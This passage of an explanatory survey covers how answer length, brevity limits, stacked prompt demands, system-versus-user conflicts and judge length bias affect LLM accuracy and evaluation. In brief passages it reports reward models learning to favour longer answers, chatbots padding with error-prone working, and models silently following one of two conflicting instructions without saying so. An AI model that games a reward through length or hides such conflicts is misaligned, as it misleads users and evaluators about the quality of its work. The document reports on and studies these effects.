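Running out of facts was the only explanation that passed its test, but the others may still hold in different tasks. The planted errors were mostly a weak test of whether mistakes spread, because little else in a biography depends on the exact date of birth. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks with one exact long answer, such as multiplying matrices. When they altered parts of an answer in progress,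 errors led to later errors, and the correctness of the whole answer so far mattered more than that of the most recent part. Greater length also lowered accuracy on its own, though only up to a limit. Both effects that Zhao and colleagues rejected for biographies therefore occur in other tasks, and errors seem especially likely to spread in a procedure or calculation whose later steps build on earlier ones.

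A model can also get a fact wrong in a long answer that it gets right in a short one. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 small open models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on five factual questions about each of 600 topics. The models received the questions both one at a time and all five at once. Nearly all the models were more accurate when the questions came one at a time. When a model got a question right in only one format, it was usually when the question was asked alone. In those cases, the model had the knowledge but failed to retrieve it for the longer answer.

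In the combined answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first question to 30.1% for the fifth. The drop probably overstates the effect of position, because a model wrote the questions from a Wikipedia article and may have started with the easier ones. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also found that an answer was more likely to be correct if the previous one was. This could be because errors spread or because some topics were easier than others.

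One of Zhao and colleagues' examples looks like a retrieval failure. GPT-4o's 200-word biography of an Indian judge wrongly dated his appointment as chief justice to 2009, although its 100-word version had given February 2010.

### More errors, but also more facts

Precision makes the 500-word biography look slightly worse than the 100-word one. Other measures make it look hopeless or much better.

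Suppose an evaluator counts how many answers contain no errors. If errors were independent, about 32% of the 100-word biographies would pass (0.945²⁰), and practically none of the 500-word ones would (0.905¹⁰⁰). This scoring penalizes length even when precision stays the same. If every statement had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, 23% of answers with 5 statements would contain an error, and so would 56% of answers with 16 statements. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a test of models that interpret chest X-rays, answers with at least one error averaged 1,297 characters and answers without any averaged 402. That comparison alone can't show that longer answers are less accurate per statement.

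Measures that reward coverage have the opposite tendency. In 2024, Wei and colleagues proposed a measure called F1@K for long factual answers. As *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains, it is usually impossible to list every fact that an ideal answer would contain. The evaluator instead chooses a number *K*, the number of supported facts that the user cares about getting. If an answer has *S* supported facts, then, as *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out,

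$$\text{Recall@}K=\min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2\times\text{Precision}\times\text{Recall@}K}{\text{Precision}+\text{Recall@}K}$$

The score is zero if the answer has no supported facts. For the two biographies in the example, *S* is 18.9 and 90.5. The table shows their scores, in percent, for three values of *K*.

| *K* | 100-word biography | 500-word biography |
|---|---|---|
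| 10 | 97.2 | 95.0 |
| 64 | 45.0 | 95.0 |
| 178 | 19.1 | 65.1 |

The long biography scores higher if the reader wants at least 20 facts; otherwise the short one does. Evaluators have set *K*, the number of facts wanted, to 64 and 178. According to *HalluLens* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 at *K* = 64 and 66.4 at *K* = 178, almost the same as the invented 500-word biography. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models compared, 92.8%, but scored only 73.5 at *K* = 64, presumably because its answers contained fewer facts.

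The choice of *K* can therefore decide the result, which is a good reason to distrust a single score. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) objects to a closely related measure because its *K* is "semi-arbitrary", and reports precision and the number of supported facts separately. Neither approach measures whether the facts are important. A biography can gain coverage by listing minor awards, and a bicycle repair guide can gain it by including the history of the bicycle. *Beyond Precision* (2026) addresses this by collecting the facts that matter for a question from retrieved documents and measuring how many of them the answer covers.

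A more direct approach is to weigh the harm of an error against the value of a correct fact. If each correct fact adds 1 point and each error subtracts *c* points, the 80 added facts in the biography change the score by 71.6 − 8.4*c*. They improve the answer if an error does less than about 8.5 times as much harm as a correct fact does good. That is probably true for background reading about an actor, but probably not for a tyre pressure, where one wrong number can burst the tyre.

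The model's confidence could help a reader if it showed which 8 of the 80 facts were wrong. Goren and colleagues' method of making doubtful claims vaguer relies on such signals. But Amit and colleagues found that many models' raw confidence often fails to distinguish correct individual items from incorrect ones, even when it can do so for larger parts of an answer. Reasoning made the models more accurate but made their confidence a worse guide to which parts were wrong.

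### Do large models lose accuracy by writing too much?

A maths or multiple-choice problem has one right answer, unlike a biography, which contains many facts that can each be right or wrong. Hakim (2026) argues in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* that large models often miss that answer because they write too much.

Hakim first ran 31 models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. On 115 of them (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than models with at least 70 billion. Three small and four large models then answered those 115 problems with the original prompts and with prompts that required short answers. For maths, the short-answer prompt specified a solution in under 50 words. For multiple-choice questions, it specified a letter and one sentence of explanation.

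The brief prompts reduced the large models' median answer from 197 tokens to 78 and raised their accuracy from 40.2% to 66.5%. The small models' accuracy fell 3.1 points from 84.4%. The next table shows the small models' lead on each benchmark in percentage points, with negative numbers where the large models were ahead.

| Benchmark | Problems | Lead with original prompt | Lead with brief prompt |
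|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 13 | 13.1 | −7.7 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and maths exams) | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 28 | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 |

The ranking reversed on GSM8K and MMLU-STEM, but those results come from only 24 problems. On BoolQ, brevity didn't help the large models catch up.

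Hakim chose problems on which large models had done badly, so the 26.3-point gain doesn't estimate the effect of brevity in general. The large models started with more wrong answers than right ones, so almost any change to the prompt might have raised their score. A prompt that asked for only the answer, with no reasoning, also raised it, to 61.7%. A fairer test would include a new prompt that doesn't ask for brevity.

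Hakim didn't test the brief prompts on the other 1,370 problems. If brevity made no difference there, the gain over the full set would be about 0.077 × 26.3, or 2 points. A loss of 2.2 points on those problems would cancel it out. Hakim also acknowledges that the large models in this experiment were more prone to the problem than large models in general, and describes the reduction in the gap as an upper bound.

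The format of the answers may explain part of the gain. The original multiple-choice prompt contained only the question and the word "Answer:", while the brief prompt told the model to give a letter. The scoring program looked for a letter and marked the answer wrong if it couldn't find one. BoolQ was the only benchmark whose original prompt already specified the form of the answer ("Yes" or "No"), and the only one on which the gap didn't shrink. Hakim attributes this to reading comprehension needing more elaboration, which is also possible. The program correctly extracted 98.5% of a random sample of 200 answers, but misread answers would be especially common among problems selected because large models scored badly on them.

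This objection doesn't apply to GSM8K, since neither maths prompt specified a form for the final answer. However, the 512-token cap on that test could have cut off some of the longer solutions before they reached a result. The four large models were versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek from 2023 and 2024, without hidden reasoning. These results are weak evidence that writing less makes a model more accurate, but better evidence that a bare prompt can make a large model look less able than it is.

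### When short limits cause errors

Short limits reduce accuracy most obviously when the model has to work through a problem in its visible answer. *Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models* (2026) reports accuracy on problems from a mathematics competition as the token budget shrinks.

| Token budget | Average words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 220 | 69.4% |
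| 400 | 120 | 61.9% |
| 320 | 97 | 60.6% |
| 180 | 56 | 51.1% |
| 135 | 42 | 43.4% |
| 100 | 31 | 41.9% |

The unlimited condition covered about 50 more problems than the others, so the first drop isn't an exact comparison, but this doesn't affect the later drops. Those were much steeper in the competition's speed round for pairs, where accuracy fell from 57.4% with a 400-token budget to 22.9% with a 100-token budget.

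The number of words a model needs to answer accurately depends on the size of the problem. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) turned off hidden reasoning in GPT-5.2 and gave it puzzles such as finding matching pairs in a list, with instructions to use exactly 50, 100 or 200 words of working. With 50 or 100 words, it fell well short of full accuracy. With 200, it was almost perfect on two kinds of puzzle at one input size, but for any fixed number of words, accuracy fell as the inputs got longer. A length limit in a system prompt applies to every request, so a limit that works for small problems can fail on large ones.

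An instruction to be brief can also lead a model to leave out a correction. Suppose a user asks which oil to put on a bicycle's brake pads. The right answer is none, because oil stops the brakes from working. A model can say this in a few words, but "answer in a few words" suggests that the user wants the name of an oil.

*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of failure with questions based partly on satirical news. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. A good answer has to explain that there is no such plan, which takes more words than naming a country. The study compared neutral system prompts with ones such as "Answer the question briefly", using several wordings of each. Asking for brevity significantly changed the results of 11 of the 17 models and lowered resistance to misinformation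 by up to 20%. The tests included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet but deliberately left out reasoning models.

Hidden reasoning should recover much of the accuracy that short answers lose in calculations, as it did with strict formats in Lee and colleagues' tests. It may help less with correcting false assumptions in a question. A model could detect one in its hidden reasoning and still leave the correction out of a ten-word answer.

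The best evidence from newer models comes from a length limit that Anthropic added to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, on April 16, 2026. The limit was 25 words between tool calls (actions such as opening a file or running a test) and 100 words for the final response unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal tests had found no loss of quality. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit on April 20.

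Both models use hidden reasoning, so hidden reasoning evidently doesn't always prevent a short limit from lowering accuracy. The cause is unclear. The limit might have made the models reason less as well as write less, or leave out notes that would have helped them later in the task. The drop was small and appeared in only one evaluation, and programming over many steps is very different from answering a single question. Measuring how much a short limit still lowers accuracy would require varying both the word limit and the reasoning setting on a frontier model of late 2026, and no published experiment appears to have done this.

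### Which effect to expect

The likely effect of a longer answer depends on what the extra words would contain. If they would mostly be facts from memory, precision should fall, especially when the subject is narrow or obscure. For example, 500 words on the childhood of a little-known judge are more likely to contain errors than a 500-word biography of a famous actor. Giving the model documents or web search should let it write more before it runs out of reliable facts, though Zhao and colleagues didn't test this.

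If the extra words would show the steps used to reach the answer, a longer answer should be more accurate when hidden reasoning is off. When it is on, visible length should matter much less for a single calculation. In a long procedure or program, errors that carry into later steps are probably a bigger concern than the model running out of facts, so it makes sense to check the early steps first.

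A tight length limit is risky, even for a model that reasons well, when it could cut a correction, a warning or a caveat. A prompt writer can reduce this risk by allowing the model to exceed the limit when a question contains a mistake. This exception needs testing too, because Anthropic's limit had a similar one for final responses that needed more detail, and the drop occurred anyway.

For an easy question that needs none of these things, a short answer is probably as accurate as a long one, and quicker to read. The short tyre answer covered the question in 46 words. With a 15-word limit, it would have had to leave out either the drying time or the pressure. A 300-word answer would have room for reasons and exceptions, such as cuts near the valve, and a current model should get most of these right because they are common knowledge. To fill 1,500 words, the model would have to add details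 like the chemistry of particular brands of glue, where it is more likely to make something up.

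## Prompts that make many demands at once

Many system prompts make far more than three demands. Suppose the mechanic's prompt becomes "You are an experienced bicycle mechanic. Answer in numbered steps, in at most 300 words and in a friendly tone", followed by a dozen exclusions, such as no jargon, no brand names and no exclamation marks. That makes 16 demands, which isn't unusual. The prompts in *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark built from real AI agent applications, average 1,723 words and about 12 demands each.

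Such demands can conflict. Exact pressures, reasons and friendly remarks must all fit in the same 300 words. A ban on jargon may rule out "vulcanising", the word the reader needs when buying the glue. Numbered steps make little sense if the user only asks whether it is safe to ride home on a slow puncture.

### Meeting every demand

Meeting many demands at once is hard even when they don't interfere with each other, because small chances of failure add up, as the chances of error do in a long answer. If failures are independent, a model that meets each of the 16 demands 95% of the time would meet all of them in 44% of its answers.

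Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on short texts with 1 to 12 demands drawn from 36 types, and checked every demand with a program. GPT-5.5, the best model, met all the demands less than half the time once there were seven. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below half at six demands, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. Failures were close to independent, with an average correlation of 0.07 between pairs of demands, so a model that misses each demand about 10% of the time will fail about half of its seven-demand answers.

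The type of demand mattered a great deal. The models always wrote the required number of paragraphs when that was the only demand, but only 40% of the time across all loads. They avoided a particular word 98% of the time when that was the only demand and 90% across all loads. To count, a model has to keep track of the whole answer, but it can avoid a word by making the same simple choice each time. The dozen exclusions in the mechanic's prompt are therefore probably less of a problem than the word limit. Some counting demands are harder even alone. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o wrote the right number of sentences in 73% of attempts and avoided forbidden words in 95%.

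The limit of seven demands probably doesn't apply to ordinary prompts, because some of Vasileva's demands were very odd, such as palindromic sentences and hidden messages. On average, the models met a single demand only 71% of the time. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews a test with more natural conversations, written by experts and scored on up to 20 criteria each. GPT-5 with reasoning met every criterion in about 78% of them. An LLM judge graded those answers, though, and such judges can be lenient. In another experiment that Kutomanov describes, 65.7% of answers met all ten of their instructions according to a judge, but only 21.3% did according to a program.

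Asking the model to plan its answer first didn't help in Vasileva's tests. Having it check and revise its answer, or taking the best of five attempts, typically let the model handle only one or two more demands.

### IFScale: up to 500 instructions

The best-known test of large numbers of instructions is IFScale. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) ran it on 20 models in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* The model writes a business report, and each instruction requires it to include one exact word, such as "accountability". The number of instructions rises from 10 to 500 in steps of 10, with five runs at each level. A program counts how many of the words appear in the report. The table shows the percentage of instructions that each of six models followed.

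| Model | 10 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 99.6 | 98.4 | 84.8 | 68.9 |
| o3, high reasoning effort | 100 | 99.6 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 62.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 95.4 | 74.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 98.0 | 94.4 | 77.2 | 42.9 |
| GPT-4o | 94.0 | 82.8 | 49.0 | 22.2 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 98.0 | 78.0 | 43.4 | 16.6 | 8.5 |

Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe three patterns of decline. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were nearly perfect up to at least 150 instructions, then dropped off. GPT-4.1 declined fairly steadily. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost most of its accuracy early and then levelled off at a low level.

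These percentages are shares of instructions followed, so the share of reports that include every required word would be lower. If misses were independent, a model that follows 98.4% of 100 instructions would produce a complete report only about 20% of the time.

Jaroslawicz and colleagues measured the effect of order by dividing the error rate in the last third of the instruction list by the error rate in the first third. The ratio tended to peak at around 150 to 200 instructions and mostly fell back to between 1.0 and 1.5 at 300 or more. For GPT-4.1 mini, it was 1.50 at 50 instructions, 3.37 at 100, 2.89 at 250 and 1.62 at 500. This is probably because a model drops the later instructions first as the list grows, then drops instructions throughout the list once there are far too many to follow.

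Models don't always follow early instructions better than late ones. At 100 instructions, Claude Opus 4 missed early words more often than late ones, with a late-to-early error ratio of 0.28, although that figure rests on only a few dozen errors. Vasileva shuffled up to 12 demands and found that their order had almost no effect. Putting the most important demand first is sensible in a very long prompt but probably makes little difference in a short one.

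When prompts contained many instructions, models mostly failed by leaving out a required word. Less often, they wrote a near miss, such as "accountable" instead of "accountability". With 500 instructions, Llama 4 Scout left out about 35 words for every near miss.

An LLM judge found that the reports mostly remained coherent. The main exceptions were those by o3 and o4-mini, which wrote much less than most of the other top models. At 500 instructions, o3's reports were about 1,500 tokens long, so roughly every third word had to come from the list.

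### Have newer models removed the limit?

Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a May 2026 re-run of IFScale. Newer models followed all 500 instructions to include particular words, so Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, had to build a vocabulary of 10,000 words to find their limits. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at about 750 instructions. At 5,000, Claude Opus 4.7 followed about half of the instructions and GPT-5.5 followed 99%.

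Some of the failures were also new. Above 5,000 instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes spent its whole output budget on hidden reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and left a note that it couldn't fit so many terms into a coherent report.

Arize concludes that prompts can now be extremely detailed, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. GPT-5.5 can include thousands of listed words in a report, but including a word is one of the easiest things to ask for, and a report can get longer to fit more words, unlike an answer limited to 300 words. In Vasileva's test, GPT-5.5 failed more than half the time when given seven mixed demands.

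*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) used prompts closer to an ordinary system prompt. The models had to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules. Five rules set the word count, the number of paragraphs, the first word and the closing sentence, and banned exclamation marks. The others required or banned particular words. The table shows the percentage of essays that followed every rule.

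| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0 |

A current model will probably follow all of a dozen simple, compatible rules most of the time, but with 40 such rules, most answers will break at least one.

The load on a model also depends on how much of the answer each rule affects, as well as on the number of rules. Kutomanov had GPT-4o mini copy meaningless text while replacing certain words with others. The model could handle 37 or 38 replacement rules before its accuracy fell below 95%, but only 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing. By analogy, "use a friendly tone", which affects every sentence, is probably harder to follow than "end with the tyre pressure".

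Extra demands can also make the answer worse. Kutomanov describes an experiment in which adding a requirement about form lowered a model's accuracy on school maths problems from 93% to 27%. This is an extreme result from a single model, but a developer who checks only whether answers follow the rules would miss such a drop in accuracy.

### Demands that contradict each other

Long prompts are also more likely to contain contradictions. Before testing, Vasileva's software discarded combinations of demands that no text could satisfy. It rejected about 32% of combinations of four demands and about 98% of combinations of twelve. People choose demands more sensibly than a random generator, but they add them over months and may forget the earlier ones. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, found that growing conflict between instructions was an important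 reason for the decline in performance. Vasileva found little sign of such conflict, but she had already removed the impossible combinations.

Some contradictions are obvious once someone looks for them. *ConInstruct* (2025), a benchmark of conflicting instructions, gives the example of a prompt that demands exactly three bullet points and also forbids bullet points. Others appear only when someone counts the words. Suppose a system prompt sets three demands for repair questions: "at most 150 words", "at least ten steps" and "explain every step". Here are ten steps for the tyre without explanations:

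1. Take the wheel off the bicycle.
2. Pull the tube out of the tyre.
3. Pump it up and find the hole.
4. Feel inside the tyre for a thorn.
5. Sand a 3 cm circle around the hole.
6. Spread vulcanising glue over the sanded circle.
7. Wait 5 minutes before touching the glue.
8. Press a patch on for 1 minute.
9. Put the tube and wheel back.
10. Inflate to the pressure printed on the sidewall.

The list takes 70 words. A proper explanation of step 7 might be "Glue bonds only once its solvent has evaporated, so an early patch will peel off", which is 15 words. Ten explanations of that length bring the total to

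$$70+10\times 15=220>150$$

If "explain" means a full reason like this one, no answer based on this list can meet all three demands.

| Compromise | Words | Steps | Explained | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceed the limit | 220 | 10 | 10 | A short answer; this one is 47% over |
| Drop four steps | 132 | 6 | 6 | Four actions, perhaps including the check for a thorn |
| Explain only five steps | 145 | 10 | 5 | The reasons for the other five |
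| Cut each reason to 8 words | 150 | 10 | 10 | Most of the depth |
| Stop at the 150th word | 150 | 7 | 6 | Every instruction after spreading the glue and waiting |

The fourth compromise would pass an automatic check of all three demands. Step 7 might include "because a patch won't stick to wet glue", which gives a reason but leaves no room for conditions or exceptions. The last compromise is the worst for the reader, who ends up with glue on the tube and no instruction to apply a patch.

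For someone repairing a wheel, the best answer probably explains only the five steps where a mistake would ruin the repair. But the model can't infer that the developer would agree unless the prompt specifies which demand takes priority. One prompt in Branwen's *Some 2025 LLM System Prompts*, for example, ranks accuracy above concision and concision above elegance, though Branwen didn't test whether the ranking helped.

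Without such a rule, the choice depends on the model's tendencies. Vasileva also tested pairs of incompatible demands, such as avoiding the letter E and including the word "telephone". The models included the required word in 73% of such cases and never avoided the letter. When a ban on digits clashed with a demand for numbers that add up to a certain total, they followed the ban 91% of the time and never produced the total. A careless exclusion in a prompt might therefore keep exact quantities out of the answer.

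Models often don't mention that the instructions in a prompt conflict. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) put two opposed personas in one system prompt and tested five small and mid-sized models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The models acknowledged a conflict 72% of the time when asked directly whether the personas were compatible, but only 22% of the time in their answers to ordinary tasks. In 45% of answers, they followed one persona and ignored the other.

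One pair combined a quantitative style with plain language, which is similar to asking for both exact detail and easy reading. In this pair, 22% of answers followed only the plain style, and almost none followed only the quantitative style. Of the answers that the judge labelled as compromises, 45% leaned towards plain language. The paired styles were deliberate opposites, so the results are weak evidence about milder conflicts. Judging by these results, a developer can't rely on the model to report that a prompt contradicts itself.

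### When the user asks for something else

The demands can also come from different people and conflict. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who requests a detailed project update from an assistant whose system prompt tells it to write concise emails. To measure such conflicts, the researchers put one demand in the system prompt and an opposing one in the user's message. For length, one demand was for at least 300 words and the other for fewer than 50. Other pairs covered the number of sentences, the language, capital letters and keywords.

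The six models, all from 2024, met a single demand 75% to 91% of the time. When the system prompt and the user's message made conflicting demands, the models followed the system prompt in only 9.6% (Qwen2.5-7B) to 45.8% (GPT-4o mini) of answers on average. The models' own preferences explain some of these low rates. With both demands in the user's message, Qwen strongly favoured the shorter length and Llama-3.1-8B the longer one. A developer who tested a demand for brevity only on Qwen could easily credit the prompt for short answers that the model already favoured.

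In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on 41 conflicts about form and style between the system prompt and the user's message. To isolate the effect of placing a demand in the system prompt, they added a control in which both demands were in the user's message. Compliance with the system prompt ranged from 10% for Llama-3.1-8B to 96%. Compared with the control, placing a demand in the system prompt made three models more likely to follow it, with an increase of 45 percentage points for Gemma 4 31B. It made three others less likely to follow it and had almost no effect on the remaining two. One of those two was Gemma 3 27B, whose chat template has no system role and just adds the system prompt to the user's message.

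More recent models seem to do better overall. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on a broader set of conflicts, and the models followed the system prompt's requirement in 84.6% of cases on average. There appears to be no published test of how the strongest models of late 2026 handle conflicting demands for brevity and detail.

A low score on these tests can reflect correct behavior. If a developer writes "give detailed answers" as a default, a user who asks for two sentences should get two sentences. But if the system prompt limits length because the text has to fit on a small screen, the user's request shouldn't override the limit. The system prompt should make clear whether users can override an instruction. Geng and colleagues found that labelling the two conflicting demands and stating which had priority raised compliance from 47.0% to 71.4%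 for GPT-4o, and from 20.3% to 76.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Prompts that don't transfer between models

A prompt that works well on one model can fail on another because models differ in their defaults and in how they resolve conflicts. In Eliav's controlled experiment, moving 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised the share that Claude Haiku 4.5 followed by 6.6 percentage points but lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 8.7. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference.

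Layout had a similarly uneven effect. With 40 rules, Gemini 3.5 Flash's compliance was 18.1 points lower when the rules were written in prose than when they were in plain lines, while the other four models changed by less than a point. In many of the failed cases, Gemini's visible answer contained a fragment of its rule-checking instead of an essay. Testing the prose version only on Claude would have missed this problem.

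Branwen, a writer and researcher, gives a more dramatic example, though it is only an anecdote. A user complained that Claude 4 models couldn't make even the simplest grammar suggestions on his blog posts. The cause was an old ChatGPT system prompt he had copied into Claude, which made it say almost nothing. Branwen doesn't reproduce the prompt, so it is uncertain why it had this effect. It may have contained strong demands for brevity, written to restrain a wordier model, that Claude followed more literally.

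Other users report that their prompts add the appearance of a trait without its benefits. These are anecdotes too, and few of these users have compared answers with and without the prompt. One user said that a system prompt had no visible effect on ChatGPT but made Claude add obviously wrong criticisms to plainly true claims. When the same user asked for the biblical story of Balaam, Claude added that the talking donkey was hard to believe from a rationalist perspective, but did not question the angel or the prophecy. A demand for scepticism may be useful for research questions, but this request didn't need it.

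Chatbot developers face the same problem, because one system prompt has to serve every conversation. Breunig (2026) compared the prompts for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 and 5.1 in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*. The comparison relies on a leaked text, which may not match what Anthropic used.

The 5.0 prompt told Claude to write reports, technical documentation and explanations in prose, with no bullets or numbered lists unless the user asked for them. The 5.1 prompt allows lists when the user asks or when the content has enough parts that a list makes it clearer. It also says to avoid formatting in friendly, personal or emotional conversations because formatting makes the tone more formal.

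Breunig thinks the old rule was partly responsible for a style he disliked, in which Claude packed short, list-like points into dense paragraphs. He didn't test this, but it is plausible, because a model can obey a ban on bullets without changing how it organises its points. The new rule is narrower and states its purpose, so the model has more information for handling cases the rule doesn't mention.

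If the leaked texts are accurate, the change may also reduce the effect of some instructions that users add themselves. A user who wanted numbered steps for the tyre repair had to ask for them under the 5.0 prompt, but Claude might number the steps without being asked under 5.1.

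## Why judges prefer longer answers, and how scores are corrected for it

A developer who rewrites a system prompt often checks the result by having a judge, either a person or a language model, compare the new answers with the old ones. If the new prompt includes instructions to be detailed, its answers are usually longer. Many judges prefer longer answers even when the extra words add nothing, so the new prompt can win without improving the answers.

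*Penalizing Length* (2025) defines this bias formally. Take a set of answers that all have length ℓ and the same true quality *q*, and let *J* be the score the judge gives. Then

$$\text{Bias}(\ell)=\mathbb{E}[J\mid \ell]-q$$

A judge with length bias gives scores that drift above or below *q* as ℓ changes. The paper studies automatic tools that rate machine translations, and these tools tend to penalize long translations. Nobody can look up *q* for answers to everyday questions, so researchers either construct pairs of answers that should be equally good or use statistics to estimate how much of a score comes from length.

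### Where the preference comes from

People clearly prefer longer answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that sometimes shows users two answers and asks which is better. An answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Some of the longer answers were probably better, so the gap overstates the bias. But users also preferred answers that took longer to load, though the delay can't have improved the text. Scale AI suggests that people read the wait as a sign of careful thought. They may read length the same way, as a sign of effort that is easier to see than quality.

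Judges can see that an answer is short faster than they can check its facts. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models rate deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than those that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

Language models can pick up the preference in training. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes research in which reward models learned to score long answers higher even when the added text didn't help. It also describes chatbots writing long chains of working for trivial calculations. The working introduced errors, so these answers were less accurate than short, direct ones. GPT-4, acting as the judge, still tended to prefer the long answers, even when they were wrong.

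*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2025) separates two influences on a judge's preference, desirability (which covers things like correctness and consistency) and the amount of information in the answer. Its experiments suggest that length affects judgments mainly through the amount of information. If so, judges are mostly rewarding content rather than length itself, though some of that content may not be useful to the person who asked.

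### Are current judges still biased?

Two tests from 2026 seem to disagree on whether judges prefer longer answers. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every model, which is practically zero.

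Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested judges on 50 pairs, each containing an answer and a padded version about 2.8 times as long, written so that a fair judge should call a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer version minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

| Judge | Bias towards the padded answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
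| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Claude preferred the shorter version by a net six pairs out of 50, which could easily be chance. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are much too large to be chance.

All five of these judges were also among the 21 that Norman and colleagues tested, so the difference must come from the tests. The answers in a padded pair differ in nearly nothing but length. Most MT-Bench pairs also differ in correctness or relevance, which are better grounds for the judge's choice. *AudioJudge* (2025) supports this explanation. Every model it tested as a judge of spoken answers preferred the longer of two answers that people had rated equal. One of these models still ranked the competing systems almost exactly as people did, because only about 20% of the pairs were ties.

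Two system prompts given to the same model often produce answers of similar quality, and length is most likely to determine which one a judge prefers when quality is similar. A judge that is reliable for ranking different models may therefore be unreliable for comparing prompts.

The near-zero correlations have other limits. Norman and colleagues used a single set of judging instructions, switched off hidden reasoning where they could, and warn against concluding that the problem is solved. A plain correlation also can't separate bias from quality. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that models judging answers about images still show the bias, and are even more sensitive to wordiness than to the order in which they see the two answers.

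Formatting can be a bigger problem than length. When Soumik showed judges the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, four of the five strongly preferred the Markdown version, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. Two human annotators chose it only 57% of the time on average. A prompt that asks for numbered steps may therefore raise scores through both the layout and the added length.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

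*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known correction. AlpacaEval tests a model on 805 instructions. The tested model and a baseline model both answer each instruction, and an LLM judge estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. GPT-4 Turbo was both the baseline and the judge.

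Dubois and colleagues asked what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. To estimate this, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{\text{sd}(\ell_m-\ell_b)}\Big)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

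Here σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) turns any number into a probability, *m* is the tested model and *b* is the baseline. The first term measures how good the model is in general. In the length term, ℓ is the length of an answer, sd is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's choice. Because tanh flattens out, going from 1,000 extra words to 2,000 changes the term little. The last term adjusts for γₓ, the difficulty of instruction *x*.

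The corrected win rate comes from the same formula with the length term set to zero:

$$\text{corrected win rate}=100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

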